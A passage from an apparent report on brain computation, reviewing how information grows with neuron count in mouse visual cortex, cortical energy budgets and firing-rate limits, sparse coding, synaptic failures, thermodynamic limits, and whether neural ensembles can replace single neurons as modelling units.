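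The shared error limits how precise the whole population can be, but it is hard to detect in pairs of neurons. In this example, it produces a correlation of about 0.01 between two neurons that both fire more, or both fire less, as the angle increases. If one fires more and the other fires less, the correlation is about −0.01. In a population with equal numbers of both types, the average correlation is close to zero. Kafashan and colleagues point out that the correlations that limit precision are usually hidden by much larger ones that don't. To find the limit, experimenters therefore have to record many neurons at once and measure how information grows as they include more.

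### How far information grows in the mouse visual cortex

Kafashan and colleagues made such recordings in the primary visual cortex of awake mice, where the cortex first processes signals from the eyes. They showed the mice faint gratings drifting in eight directions and recorded 273 to 386 neurons at once in 16 sessions. They then measured how well a linear decoder could tell two directions apart. The decoder multiplies each neuron's response by a weight and adds up the results.

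Information grew more slowly than the number of neurons. When the team shuffled the trials, so that the neurons' responses came from different presentations of the same stimulus, the correlations disappeared and information grew in proportion to the number of neurons. Correlated noise was therefore responsible for the slowdown. The team fitted a curve with the same form as Moreno-Bote's formula:

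*I = 1 / (1/(cN) + 1/I∞)*

Here *c* is the information each neuron adds at first and *I∞* is the ceiling. This curve fitted better than a straight line for almost every pair of directions. It reaches 95% of the ceiling at *N* = 19*I∞*/*c*, which the team estimated at tens of thousands of neurons. That is around a hundred times the usual figure of a few hundred, but the code is still redundant because the mouse's primary visual cortex has hundreds of thousands of neurons.

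If 95% of the information takes 20,000 neurons, the same curve reaches 50% at about 1,050 neurons and 90% at about 9,500. A recording of 330 neurons would contain only about a quarter of the information. The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether the curve keeps its shape far beyond the measured range.

In these data, the neurons needed for a signal also depend on what the rest of the brain has to distinguish. One neuron can contribute to many signals, so the results don't divide the cortex into fixed pools. The team could choose about 30% of the recorded neurons that held 90% of the recorded information about one pair of directions, but those neurons held only about 55% of the information about a neighbouring pair. When the decoder had to distinguish all the directions, choosing the neurons carefully was no better than choosing them at random.

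Stringer, Michaelos and colleagues (2021), in *High precision coding in visual cortex*, recorded up to 50,000 mouse neurons at once. A decoder could distinguish angles with a threshold of 0.35° from activity in the primary visual cortex, and 0.37° from activity in higher visual areas. Mice in behavioural experiments do almost a hundred times worse; one laboratory found a threshold of 29°. Stringer and colleagues concluded that the parts of the brain that read the visual signals, not noise in the signals themselves, limit the animals' performance.

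In *Noisy solo neurons show consistency in groups*, a news article from Janelia, the research campus where the team works, co-author Marius Pachitariu suggests that other studies found tighter limits because they recorded fewer neurons. The number of neurons can explain only part of the gap. In one of Kafashan and colleagues' sessions, 330 neurons gave a threshold of about 15°. The threshold falls with the square root of the information, so even if information had grown in proportion to the number of neurons, recording 50,000 would have lowered the threshold only to about 1.2°. Other differences between the experiments, such as the faint moving gratings that Kafashan and colleagues used, must account for the rest.

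### Does information have a ceiling?

Moosavi and colleagues reanalysed recordings that Stringer and colleagues had made of 17,631 to 21,469 neurons in each of five mice, with about a thousand trials for each degree of angle. They found no ceiling within reach. Their method separates the population's noise into independent patterns, in each of which many neurons vary together. The total information is

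*I = Σ (S × overlapᵢ / varianceᵢ)*

where *S* is the squared size of the change in average activity between two stimuli, and *overlapᵢ* is the fraction of *S* that lies along pattern *i*. As the team includes more neurons, *S* grows in proportion to their number. If a pattern's variance grows equally fast, adding neurons doesn't increase the information available from that pattern. If all of the signal lay along such patterns, the total could level off. But information keeps growing if enough of the signal lies along patterns whose variance grows more slowly.

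A pattern's overlap with the signal was proportional to its variance raised to a power γ. Information grows in proportion to the number of neurons when γ = 1 and reaches a ceiling when γ = 2. For one mouse, the team calculated that the ceiling appears at a critical value of γ = 1.86, and they measured γ = 1.42. At the measured value, information would grow as the number of neurons to the power 0.52, so ten times as many neurons would give 3.3 times the information. After correcting for the limited number of trials, the team still found γ below the critical value in every mouse.

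The next table compares three kinds of growth, with the information in 300 neurons set to 1. For the saturating curve, I assume that the information in 20,000 neurons reaches 95% of the ceiling.

| Neurons | Independent neurons | Saturating curve | Power of 0.52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3,000 | 10 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 30,000 | 100 | 4.4 | 11 |
| 300,000 | 1,000 | 4.5 | 36 |

The last two columns agree at 3,000 neurons but differ by a factor of eight at 300,000. This illustrates one of Moosavi and colleagues' main objections to earlier work, that a saturating curve can fit a limited recording well even if information has no ceiling. They also criticise Rumyantsev and colleagues, who found saturation after reducing their recordings to a few dimensions. Moosavi and colleagues applied that method to simulated neurons whose information grows without limit, and it wrongly indicated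 saturation.

The conclusion that information grows "without limit" is also an extrapolation, since it assumes that the two power laws continue to hold in larger populations. It can't be literally true of a brain, because the eye supplies a limited amount of information and the visual cortex has a limited number of neurons. The disagreement is about whether information levels off in populations smaller than the whole visual cortex.

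The two sides disagree less about pool size than they seem to. Both find that noise correlations make the code redundant and that useful information continues to accumulate well beyond the first few hundred neurons. A few hundred may still be enough for what a mouse does in an experiment. Kafashan and colleagues' threshold of 15° from about 330 neurons is within the range of 6.6° to 40° that they cite from behavioural studies, although the stimuli differed. But a model built only to match that performance would discard finer information that the mouse may use for something else. Stringer and colleagues suggest that this information might feed into a further computation.

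### Counting dimensions instead

Redundancy should also reduce the number of different patterns of activity a population can produce. One can treat the activity of *N* neurons at any moment as a point in a space with *N* dimensions, one for each neuron. If all the neurons were perfect copies, the points would lie on a line, and if the neurons belonged to 100 pools of copies, the points would fill at most 100 dimensions. Once a recording included a neuron from every pool, adding more neurons would add only the dimensions due to each neuron's private noise.

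Mazzucato, Fontanini and La Camera (2016), in *Stimuli Reduce the Dimensionality of Cortical Activity*, found that the number of dimensions of activity in the sensory cortex of alert rats grew in proportion to the number of neurons sampled. The growth was slower while the animals were responding to a stimulus than between trials. On its own, proportional growth suggests that the neurons don't carry copies of the same signal, but the growth might stop in a larger sample.

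Dahmen, Recanatesi and colleagues (2026), in *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity*, tested larger groups. They analysed existing recordings of 125 to 520 neurons per session in the visual cortex of mice looking at a blank grey screen. They measured dimensionality with the participation ratio, which uses the variance λ of the activity along each independent pattern:

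*D = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²*

If ten patterns have equal variance, *D* is 10. If one of the ten has 90% of the variance and the others share the rest, *D* is only about 1.2. The same quantity can be calculated from the covariances between neurons:

*D = N / (1 + v² + (N − 1)(m² + s²))*

Here *v* measures how much the neurons differ in variance, *m* is the average covariance between pairs and *s* is the spread of those covariances, all relative to the average variance. The formula has almost the same form as the one for the effective number of neurons, and *D* cannot exceed 1/(*m*² + *s*²) in a large population. This limit applies even if the covariances are not positive on average. If *m* is zero and *s* is 0.03, the limit is about 1,100.

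In the recordings, *s* was much larger than *m* while the brain stayed in one state, so most of the limit came from many weak correlations, some positive and some negative. Dahmen and colleagues calculated that dimensionality levels off by a few thousand neurons. They checked this kind of extrapolation against recordings of up to 10,000 neurons in the frontal cortex. Predictions from 275 of those neurons agreed well with the dimensionality of the larger samples.

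Moosavi and colleagues cite recordings of spontaneous activity in the mouse forebrain in which the number of reliable dimensions kept growing as more neurons were recorded, up to about a million. This seems to contradict the previous result, but both could be true, because the participation ratio gives little weight to low-variance patterns and can level off while the number of patterns keeps growing. For example, if the second-largest pattern has a quarter of the variance of the largest, the third has a ninth, and so on, the participation ratio never exceeds 2.5, even with a million patterns. Dahmen and colleagues note that their result may not hold for every measure of dimensionality.

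The choice of measure matters because low-variance patterns can carry useful information. Kafashan and colleagues found that a few dimensions contained much of the noise correlation but not a correspondingly large share of the information about direction. In Moosavi and colleagues' analysis, information could not keep growing without low-variance patterns. Replacing the population with its most prominent patterns could therefore reproduce most of its variance but lose much of the information it provides to the rest of the brain about the stimulus. A levelling participation ratio is evidence that neurons don't vary independently, but it doesn't show that they are copies of one another.

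### Ten bits per second

The most extreme argument for redundancy starts from the low information rate of human behaviour, which Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate at about 10 bits per second in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*. A fast typist produces two words a second, or about ten characters, and English is so predictable that each character carries roughly one bit. Someone who memorises a scrambled Rubik's cube in 5.5 seconds takes in about 65 bits, or 12 per second. The other tasks they list range from about 5 to 50 bits per second.

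Zheng and Meister estimate that a single cortical neuron can transmit about 10 bits per second, roughly the output of a whole person, since a spike carries roughly two bits and a neuron fires a few times a second. Even at one spike per second, the reference brain's neurons would together transmit 2e11 bits per second, or 2e10 times the person's output. This could be because vast numbers of neurons carry the same signals, but Zheng and Meister don't draw that conclusion. They call the gap between the information rates of the senses and behaviour, which they put at a factor of 1e8, an unexplained paradox.

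Redundancy alone could not plausibly explain a factor of 2e10. If every neuron belonged to a pool of 2e10 exact copies, the reference brain would have only five different signals. In mice, the number of reliable dimensions keeps increasing with the number of neurons, up to a million, which is hard to reconcile with redundancy on that scale, even allowing for the difference between mice and people.

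A low output rate is also weak evidence of how much computation produces the output, as factoring RSA-240 showed. The typist's brain has to recognise the letters, keep track of the text and control ten fingers, but the calculation counts only which keys she presses. It treats the force and exact timing of each keystroke as noise because they don't matter to the task. More directly, the visual cortex of Stringer and colleagues' mice distinguished angles almost a hundred times more finely than mice do in behavioural tests, so the precision of behaviour was a poor guide to the precision of the signals behind it.

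Zheng and Meister consider the objection that the brain might absorb much more information unconsciously. They discuss experiments in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes, which reorganised part of their visual cortex. If the stripes narrowed the range of angles the kittens saw from 180° to 40°, learning the new range would require only log₂(180/40), or about two bits. This is a reasonable estimate of what the kittens learned about the distribution of angles, but it doesn't measure the activity needed to learn it, which involved processing a long series of images.

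Zheng and Meister distinguish an "outer" brain, which handles fast sensory and motor signals, from an "inner" brain, which works with the few bits needed to control behaviour. They see plausible reasons for the outer brain to have so many neurons, but not for the inner brain, which makes the low rate more puzzling there. The studies of how information grows with neuron number come from the visual cortex, where experimenters can control the stimulus and measure how precisely neurons represent it. The correct signal is much harder to define in areas that choose what to do next, so the pool sizes found in vision may not apply to them.

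## What the energy budget implies for the neural code

Averaging requires spikes, which use energy. The brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025) describes a review of imaging studies in which the brain used only about 5% more energy during a demanding task than at rest. Neurons therefore share a nearly fixed energy supply, which limits how many spikes they can fire, and so how many signals the brain can average and how precisely.

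### How often cortical neurons can fire

Lennie's *The Cost of Cortical Computation* (2003) gives the best-known estimate of this limit. Lennie built on *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain* (2001), in which Attwell and Laughlin worked out how rodent neurons use ATP, the molecule that supplies energy inside cells. Neurons use most of their ATP to pump out the sodium that enters during electrical signalling. Attwell and Laughlin attributed 47% of signalling energy to spikes, 34% to the currents that neurotransmitter triggers in receiving cells, and 13% to maintaining the resting voltage.

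Lennie scaled these figures up to a human neuron with 17,500 synapses, 100 millimetres of axon within the grey matter and 10 millimetres of dendrites. The axon and dendrites are 2.5 times as long as a rodent's. If half the synapses release transmitter when a spike arrives, one spike uses 2.4 billion ATP molecules, 3.3 times as many as in a rat. Currents in the receiving cells use 52% of this energy and the axon uses 33%.

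He then worked out how much energy the cortex has left for spikes:

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Glucose used by the cortex | 0.40 micromoles per gram per minute |
| ATP for 475 g of cortex, at 30 per glucose molecule | 3.4e21 per minute |
| Share used by the sodium pump, about half | 1.7e21 per minute |
| Pumping needed to maintain resting voltages | 1.3e21 per minute |
| Left for spikes | 3.9e20 per minute |
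| The same, for each of 1.9e10 neurons | 3.4e8 per second |
| Pumping needed after one spike | 2.2e9 |
| Average firing rate | 0.16 per second |

A cortical neuron can therefore fire about once every six seconds on average. At that rate the cortex's 3.3e14 synapses would handle about 5e13 synaptic events per second, half the reference brain's total.

The energy left for spikes is a small difference between two large numbers, so modest errors in either can change it a lot. Lennie says that no single source of error affects the result much, but his supplement suggests otherwise. If the pump used 40% of the cortex's energy instead of 50%, the firing rate would be 0.02 spikes per second, and if it used 60%, the rate would be 0.30. The highest published figure for glucose consumption gives 0.51. When Lennie set five of his inputs to fairly extreme values that all raise the rate, it reached 0.94,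 still slightly below the reference brain's one spike per second.

Recordings usually show higher firing rates than the energy budget implies. *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks* cites averages of 1.5 to 4 spikes per second, and Attwell and Laughlin assumed 4 for rodents. Part of the gap may be real, because the human cortex uses about a third as much glucose per gram as the rat's, while each human spike uses more than three times as much ATP. Active neurons are also easier to detect with electrodes than silent ones, so recordings probably overstate the average.

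Lennie's result applies to the cortex, which has only about a fifth of the brain's neurons. Most of the others are small granule cells in the cerebellum, and their spikes use far less energy. *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum* (Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell, 2012) estimates that a rat granule cell firing three times a second uses 1.3e8 ATP molecules per second for all its signalling. That is about a twentieth of Lennie's estimate for a single spike in a human cortical neuron. A low limit on cortical firing therefore doesn't determine the average firing rate of all 1e11 neurons.

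Merkle's limit of 2e15 millimetres per second on the total distance travelled by the brain's impulses looks very loose, since at Lennie's rate impulses within the cortex cover about 3e11 millimetres per second. Merkle assigned all 10 watts of usable power to impulses in well-insulated axons, whereas most axons in Lennie's model have no insulation and use about 160 times as much energy per millimetre. Merkle also assumed one synapse per millimetre, while Lennie's anatomy gives 175, so the two estimates differ less in synaptic events than in distance.

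### How many can be active at once

An average of 0.16 spikes per second doesn't mean that every neuron fires at that rate. Lennie took ten spikes in 200 milliseconds, or 50 per second, as a strong signal. If all other neurons stay silent, the fraction that can send such a signal is

*0.16 / 50 = 1 in 312*

On the lenient assumptions, it is 1 in 53. Background firing in the other neurons would lower both figures.

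Blood flow can direct more energy to the regions that need it. The visual cortex uses about 50% more glucose when a person goes from darkness to watching a rich, flickering image. Lennie calculated that this increase would let 1 in 63 neurons there fire at 50 spikes per second if they had previously been silent, or 1 in 25 if they had already been firing at 3 spikes per second, as in one set of monkey recordings.

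The paper also gives a ceiling on the cortex's average firing rate, based on the whole brain's energy use, which later writers sometimes quote without its assumptions. On Lennie's best estimates, an average of 1.8 spikes per second would make the cortex alone use as much energy as the whole brain normally does. On the lenient estimates, the figure is 3.1. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, quotes 3.1 and rightly calls it probably optimistic. The cortex could not sustain either rate, because the rest of the brain would have no energy left.

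### What later audits changed

Attwell and Laughlin's budget overestimated the energy that spikes use. During a spike, sodium flows into the cell and potassium flows out. If the two flows overlap, they partly cancel, and more sodium has to enter to produce the same change in voltage. Attwell and Laughlin assumed that four times the theoretical minimum enters, based on measurements from the squid giant axon. In the main excitatory cells of the mammalian cortex, the factor is only 1.24. Howarth and colleagues therefore reduced spikes' share of signalling energy in the cortex from 47% to 21%, and raised the share for currents in receiving cells from 34% to 50%.

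Lennie used the squid factor too. Replacing it reduces the number of ATP molecules needed to send one spike along the axon and through the cell from 9.2e8 to about 2.9e8. With his other figures unchanged, the firing rate that the energy budget allows rises from 0.16 to about 0.22 spikes per second. The change is small because synapses use most of the energy in his estimate for a human neuron.

*Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*, a recent review, agrees that the older budgets overestimated the energy used by spikes, but suggests that they may have underestimated the energy needed to recycle the vesicles that hold transmitter. In Lennie's budget, releasing and recycling transmitter takes about 9% of a spike's energy, so even doubling that amount would only slightly lower the firing rate that the energy supply allows. The rate is more sensitive to how much energy the cortex uses for purposes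 other than spikes, which is also uncertain.

### Why costly spikes favour a sparse code

A limited energy supply forces neurons to fire rarely. In *Energy Efficient Neural Codes*, Levy and Baxter (1996) showed that keeping few neurons active could be most efficient even with a larger supply.

Suppose each neuron is either active or silent in a given time step, and a fraction *p* are active. If they are independent, each carries on average *H(p)* bits, where *H* is the same function as in the calculation for release failures. This is highest at *p* = 0.5, when silence and activity are equally likely. Now let a silent neuron use one unit of energy and an active one use *r* units. The average energy per neuron is 1 + (*r* − 1)*p*, and the quantity to maximise is

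*H(p) / (1 + (r − 1)p)*

Setting its derivative to zero gives

*log(1/p) / r = log(1/(1 − p))*, or *p = (1 − p)ʳ*

The first form means that, at the best value of *p*, activity and silence provide the same number of bits per unit of energy. Activity in a neuron provides log₂(1/*p*) bits and uses *r* units of energy, while silence provides log₂(1/(1 − *p*)) bits and uses one unit. Activity that uses more energy has to be rarer, because a rarer event carries more information.

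| Cost of activity relative to silence, *r* | Best active fraction | Bits per neuron | Bits per unit of energy | The same with half active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 16.5% | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 3.3% | 0.21 | 0.049 | 0.020 |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 0.047 | 0.0076 | 0.0020 |

When *r* is 100, each neuron carries a fifth as much information as it would with half the neurons active, but the code carries about two and a half times as much information per unit of energy.

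In Lennie's budget, ten spikes use about 140 times as much energy as maintaining a neuron's resting voltage for 200 milliseconds, and the best active fraction is about 2.6%. If a silent neuron's energy use also includes a share of everything the cortex uses apart from spikes, this ratio, *r*, falls to about 47 and the best fraction rises to 5.9%.

Both fractions are far above the 1 in 312 that the energy supply can support. For 1 in 312 to be the most efficient fraction, an active neuron would have to use about 1,800 times as much energy as a silent one. Efficiency and the limited energy supply therefore both favour sparse firing, but on Lennie's figures the supply sets the stricter limit. He notes that if 3% of neurons were active in the working parts of the cortex, only about a tenth of the cortex could be working at a time.

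The theory assumes noiseless, independent neurons and measures how many different messages they could send. Noise changes the best fraction of neurons to have active, and a brain may not need as many messages as the code allows. The theory also treats the single neuron as the unit that carries information. Silent neurons contribute information too, so the few active ones can't be counted as the only part of the population that computes.

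### Why synapses might save energy by failing

When a synapse fails to release transmitter, it saves the energy that the release and the resulting current would have used. In Lennie's budget, these two processes account for about 60% of a spike's energy when half the synapses release. Raising the failure rate from 20% to 80% would double the firing rate the energy budget allows, from 0.12 to 0.24 spikes per second.

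The failures also lose information. The earlier calculation for random input at one spike per second gave 11.4 bits per second for a connection that never fails and 5.2 for a synapse that fails half the time. By Lennie's energy estimates, the connection that never fails uses about 1.6 times as much energy but carries 2.2 times as many bits. A single synapse, considered alone, would therefore carry more bits per unit of energy if it never failed.

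Levy and Baxter argued in 2002 that a neuron can tolerate synaptic failures, which save energy, because it has to discard nearly all the information it receives anyway. A neuron with 1,000 perfectly reliable inputs, each firing once per second, would receive about 11,400 bits per second. If it also fired once per second, it could send out at most about 11.4 bits per second. *Efficient coding predicts synaptic conductance* credits Levy and Baxter, along with Goldman, with showing that random, low-probability release can increase efficiency by conserving vesicles.

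Rusakov, Savtchenko and Latham (2020), in *Noisy Synaptic Conductance*, conclude that synaptic noise increases the information transmitted only in restricted circumstances, but increases the information per release in a wider range of them. *Presynaptic stochasticity improves energy efficiency and helps alleviate the stability-plasticity dilemma* tested the idea in artificial networks that recognise objects in images, counting only the information relevant to the task and using average synaptic strength as a stand-in for energy.

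There is also evidence from real synapses. *Energy-efficient information transfer at thalamocortical synapses* describes earlier experiments on the synapses that pass signals from the retina to the thalamus, which relays them to the cortex. Larger currents in the receiving cell would have transmitted more information, but currents of the natural size transmitted the most information per unit of energy. So a synapse can be unreliable because making it more reliable would use too much energy for the information gained.

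### Averaging copies or sending different signals

Measurements from the fly eye show how much energy reliable signals can require. In 1998, Simon Laughlin and colleagues estimated that a blowfly uses about 1e4 ATP molecules to transmit one bit across a chemical synapse, and 1e6 to 1e7 through the smoothly varying voltage of a whole cell. Later authors have quoted more than 1e5 for the synapse. Laughlin's group concluded that several weak pathways use less energy per bit than one strong pathway.

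This follows from the way information grows with reliability. For a signal with random, bell-shaped noise, each sample carries

*½ log₂(1 + S)*

bits, where *S* is the variance of the signal divided by the variance of the noise. When *S* is 1, that is half a bit. One hundred neurons carrying different signals would transmit 50 bits. If all 100 carried copies of one signal and the brain averaged them, *S* would rise to 100, but the average would transmit only 3.3 bits. The energy is the same in both cases.

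With limited energy, a brain would therefore transmit more total information if its noisy neurons carried different signals. It may still need to average across neurons when an action depends on one accurate quantity. But dividing the whole cortex into pools of neurons that all carry the same signal would lose a lot of information and save no energy, which is a reason to doubt that the cortex is organized this way.

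*Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex* (Levy and Calvert, 2021) estimates that the cortex uses 0.1 watts for computation (processing inputs) and 3.5 watts for communication (sending spikes and releasing transmitter). An earlier draft, *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (2020), put computation at 0.2 watts and the ratio of communication to computation at just over 20.

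The ratio of communication energy to computation energy depends heavily on how researchers classify each process and estimate its energy use. Howarth and colleagues attributed half of the signalling energy in the rodent cortex to currents in receiving cells, which seem to be part of processing inputs. If communication does use most of the energy, it would make sense for neurons to process a lot of input internally before sending a spike, which would favour a more complicated model of the single neuron. But energy is a poor measure of how much arithmetic a process needs, and much of the brain's energy may go to carrying signals over distance, which a FLOP/s estimate doesn't count.

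### Hungry mice see less precisely

If precise coding uses energy, an animal short of food might code less precisely. Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2022), in *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity*, kept male mice at 85% of their normal body weight for two to three weeks. They let the mice eat until full before each recording, so that immediate hunger would not affect the results, and recorded neurons in the visual cortex while the mice watched moving images.

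Excitatory currents were 29% smaller in the underfed mice, which reduced the ATP needed to reverse those currents by the same proportion. The neurons still fired as often as before because they had become easier to excite. A given current changed their voltage more, and their resting voltage was 6 to 7 millivolts closer to the firing threshold.

As a result, small random fluctuations triggered spikes more often. Neurons responded to a 32% wider range of angles, and the mice were worse at fine visual discrimination. Giving them leptin, a hormone that fat cells release, restored the precision. The team found that energy use and precision can change while the average firing rate stays the same, so a limit on spikes accounts for only part of the energy budget.

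The effect was much weaker in females. Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2023), in *Sex-specific resilience of neocortex to food restriction*, found a 12% fall in ATP use and a 13% fall in selectivity for angle in females, neither statistically significant, compared with 24% and 27% in males. Female mice also kept much more of their leptin. A shortage of food doesn't always reduce precision, and the experiments don't establish how close a well-fed animal is to its limit.

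### Sparse firing against averaging

Low firing rates and reliable averaging conflict. The pool-size formula for independent neurons with Poisson spikes gives, for a precision of 10% in 50 milliseconds at Lennie's average rate,

*1 / (0.1² × 0.16 × 0.05) = 12,500 neurons*

An ensemble equivalent to 12,500 independent neurons would be much larger than the few hundred neurons that estimates based on ensembles usually assume. The noise correlation between neurons would also have to be below 0.00008, since above that value no pool of any size would be equivalent to 12,500 independent neurons. Correlations between neurons that rarely fire may well be weak, but this limit is extremely low.

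There are several ways to reduce the pool, and most of them require as many spikes as before:

| Change to the assumptions | Neurons in the pool | Spikes used |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12,500 | 100 |
| Lenient rate of 0.94 per second | 2,100 | 100 |
| Window of 500 milliseconds | 1,250 | 100 |
| Precision of 30% | 1,400 | 11 |
| Cells firing at 50 per second | 40 | 100 |
| Bursts of five spikes, same average rate | 62,500 | 500 |

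A longer window does not help with fast tasks such as recognising an image. Accepting less precision is the only change in the table that reduces the number of spikes.

A few highly active neurons can replace a large pool of slow ones. Forty neurons firing at 50 spikes per second produce the required 100 spikes in 50 milliseconds. If 1 in 312 neurons is active, those 40 belong to a population of about 12,500, so the average rate and energy use don't change. But a model that replaced the population with its average would lose track of which 40 were active.

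Bursts help signals get through unreliable synapses. If releases are independent, five spikes at one synapse are as likely to cause a release as one spike at each of five synapses. But the spikes in a burst are not independent samples of a firing rate. If whole bursts of five spikes occur at random, the Fano factor is 5, and the pool has to be five times as large for the same precision. Bursts don't save energy either, at least in the cells that relay signals from the thalamus to the cortex. *Average firing rate rather than temporal pattern determines metabolic cost of activity* found that the average rate determines how much energy these cells use for firing.

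Coordinating spikes could save much more energy. If neurons divided the spikes among themselves so that the total was exact, they would need at most ten spikes, rather than 100, for a precision of 10%.

The same figures limit how many signals the cortex can handle at once. At 0.16 spikes per second, its 1.9e10 neurons fire about 1.5e8 spikes in 50 milliseconds. If spikes are independent and each contributes to only one signal, that is enough for 1.5 million signals at 10% precision, 14 million at 30%, or 15,000 at 1%. Spreading each signal's spikes over more or fewer neurons doesn't change these totals, so the energy supply limits the number and precision of signals but doesn't determine how many neurons carry each one. A few hundred neurons per signal fits particular cases, such as a strongly driven visual cortex at five spikes per second, where 10% precision would require 400 neurons.

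### The thermodynamic ceiling

One energy limit holds whatever the unit. In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing a bit of information must release at least

*kT ln 2*

joules of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. An operation is irreversible if its inputs can't be recovered from its output, as when a neuron's decision to fire hides which inputs caused it.

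Sandberg calculates that a 20-watt brain can perform at most 1.6e22 irreversible operations per second. He uses 1.3e-21 joules per bit, but the formula gives 3.0e-21 at body temperature, so the correct limit is about 6.7e21, which is consistent with the 7e21 in Carlsmith's limit method. The corrected limit allows 6.7e10 erasures per neuron per second in the reference brain, or 6.7e7 per synapse.

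Most estimates of brain compute are far below this ceiling, but the most detailed ones come close to it. Sandberg considers running a Hodgkin-Huxley model at every synapse, with 8,000 synapses on each of 1e11 neurons. This would take about 1e21 FLOP/s, about a seventh of the corrected limit. If each operation erased several bits, a computer at body temperature could not perform the calculation on 20 watts. The brain can't be carrying out that many such operations either, although a simulation might need them to imitate physical processes that happen in the brain without any calculation.

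The ceiling doesn't apply to reversible operations, and the brain probably operates far below it. Sandberg cites Monteforte and Wolf's analysis of networks of simplified model neurons, in which each neuron lost about one bit of information per spike. If each neuron fired once per second, the reference brain would lose 1e11 bits per second, and erasing them would require only 3e-10 watts. By this estimate, each spike amounts to roughly one irreversible yes-or-no decision. But the model neurons have no dendrites, so the estimate omits any information that real dendrites discard before the cell fires.

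## The ensemble as the unit

The brain's energy supply limits how many spikes it can use for a signal, but not how many neurons share those spikes. If groups of a few hundred neurons carry most signals, a computer might replace each group with a single unit. The reference brain's 1e11 neurons would then become 5e8 groups of 200, and the estimated computing power could fall far below an estimate based on synapses. The replacement works only if the neurons in a group do the same job. Neuroscientists call several kinds of group "ensembles", and most don't meet that condition.

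### Pools, assemblies and population codes

In a pool, every neuron responds most to the same signal and adds its own noise, and the rest of the brain uses only the average. A computer doesn't have this noise, so it can store one number for the whole pool. Similarly, one reliable transistor could have replaced each set of five unreliable ones in the majority-vote adder.

The psychologist Donald Hebb described a different kind of group, the cell assembly, in his 1949 book *The Organization of Behavior*. He suggested that neurons that repeatedly fire together strengthen the synapses between them, until the group can briefly act as a closed system. *Scalable and accurate method for neuronal ensemble detection in spiking neural networks* (2021) notes that finding such groups requires recording and analysing hundreds of cells at once, which researchers have only recently been able to do.

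Activity in a few members of an assembly can set off the others, which neuroscientists call pattern completion. Suppose an assembly has 100 neurons, each neuron receives strong synapses from about half of the others, and a neuron fires when at least ten of these inputs are active. If ten members fire, each of the other 90 has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of firing, so the activity dies out. If 15 fire, about 13 more join them, and those 28 then set off nearly all the rest.

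In a population code, each neuron contributes something different. Neurons in the motor cortex, for example, fire most for arm movements in particular directions. In the 1980s, Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues showed that adding up the neurons' preferred directions, each weighted by the neuron's firing rate, predicts the direction of a reach. Suppose four neurons prefer up, right, down and left. They fire at 20, 10, 0 and 10 spikes per second for an upward reach, and at 10, 20, 10 and 0 for a rightward reach. The average rate is 10 in both cases, so a model that kept only the average would lose the direction.

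| Kind of ensemble | What the members share | What could replace the group |
|---|---|---|
| Pool | A preferred signal | One number |
| Cell assembly | Strong connections with one another | One on-off state, if the assemblies don't overlap |
| Population code | A signal that they represent jointly | As many numbers as other neurons read from the group |

Two numbers, one for each axis, could replace the four motor neurons, but only if the rest of the brain uses nothing else about them, such as the timing of their spikes or a difference between two of their rates. A modeller therefore has to know what other neurons do with a population code before compressing it, but can merge a pool without knowing what its signal is for.

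Overlap between assemblies makes it hard to treat each one as a single unit. *Neural ensembles*, a 2024 review, reports that an ensemble in the mouse's primary visual cortex contains about 10% of the neurons in a recording, and that a neuron can belong to several. With 200 neurons per assembly, the reference brain would have 5e8 assemblies if each neuron belonged to one, but 1e11 if each belonged to 200. The second figure equals the number of neurons, so replacing neurons with assemblies would not reduce the number of units.

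### Yuste's case for ensembles

Rafael Yuste, a neuroscientist at Columbia University, is a leading advocate of the view that ensembles, not single neurons, are the brain's basic functional units. He argued for it in 2015 and again in a 2024 review with Rosa Cossart and Emre Yaksi. Much of the evidence comes from the visual cortex of mice, where groups of neurons become active together within windows of 200 to 500 milliseconds. The same groups become active when the animal is seeing nothing in particular, which suggests that the cortex stores these groups and doesn't just copy the image.

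Experimenters can also create ensembles. In *Imprinting and recalling cortical ensembles* (Carrillo-Reid, Yang and colleagues, 2016), Yuste's laboratory used light to repeatedly activate a set of neurons in awake mice. The neurons then began to fire together spontaneously and still did so on consecutive days. The new ensemble did not disrupt existing ones. Stimulating a single cell could reactivate the whole set, as Hebb's theory predicts.

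The mechanism may differ somewhat from the one Hebb proposed. Alejandre-García, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Intrinsic excitability mechanisms of neuronal ensemble formation*, repeated the procedure in slices of mouse cortex. The neurons' activity became more correlated, but there were only small signs of change on the sending side of their synapses. As its title suggests, the paper instead proposes that ensembles form through changes in how easily each neuron fires. If so, a model has to store a separate excitability for each neuron. The reference brain would need 1e11 such values, far fewer than its synapses but 200 times the number of merged units.

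Another argument for ensembles, which *Stimulus encoding by specific inactivation of cortical neurons* (2024) also makes, is that single neurons are unreliable. At most, this supports the claim that a group is the smallest reliable carrier of a signal.

This evidence does not show that the members of an ensemble are interchangeable. The letters of a common word also appear together repeatedly, but they can't be replaced with their average. Yuste's ensembles are closer to assemblies and population codes than to pools. The review *Neural ensembles* describes them as an "emergent code" in which some neurons take part by firing ("onsembles") and others by falling silent ("offsembles"). A model that stored only the ensemble's average activity would not record which neurons were silent. Someone could therefore accept Yuste's view of how the brain works and still think that a computer has to represent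 every neuron.

### How many neurons a mouse can notice

Experiments that stimulate chosen neurons can show how few are enough to affect behaviour. In some, including Houweling and Brecht's, one neuron was enough. But in *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?*, Dalgleish, Russell and colleagues (2020) point out that these experiments mostly used neurons in layer 5, which sends the cortex's output to other areas. Many neurons had no effect, and the strongest effects came mainly from fast-spiking cells, which were probably inhibitory.

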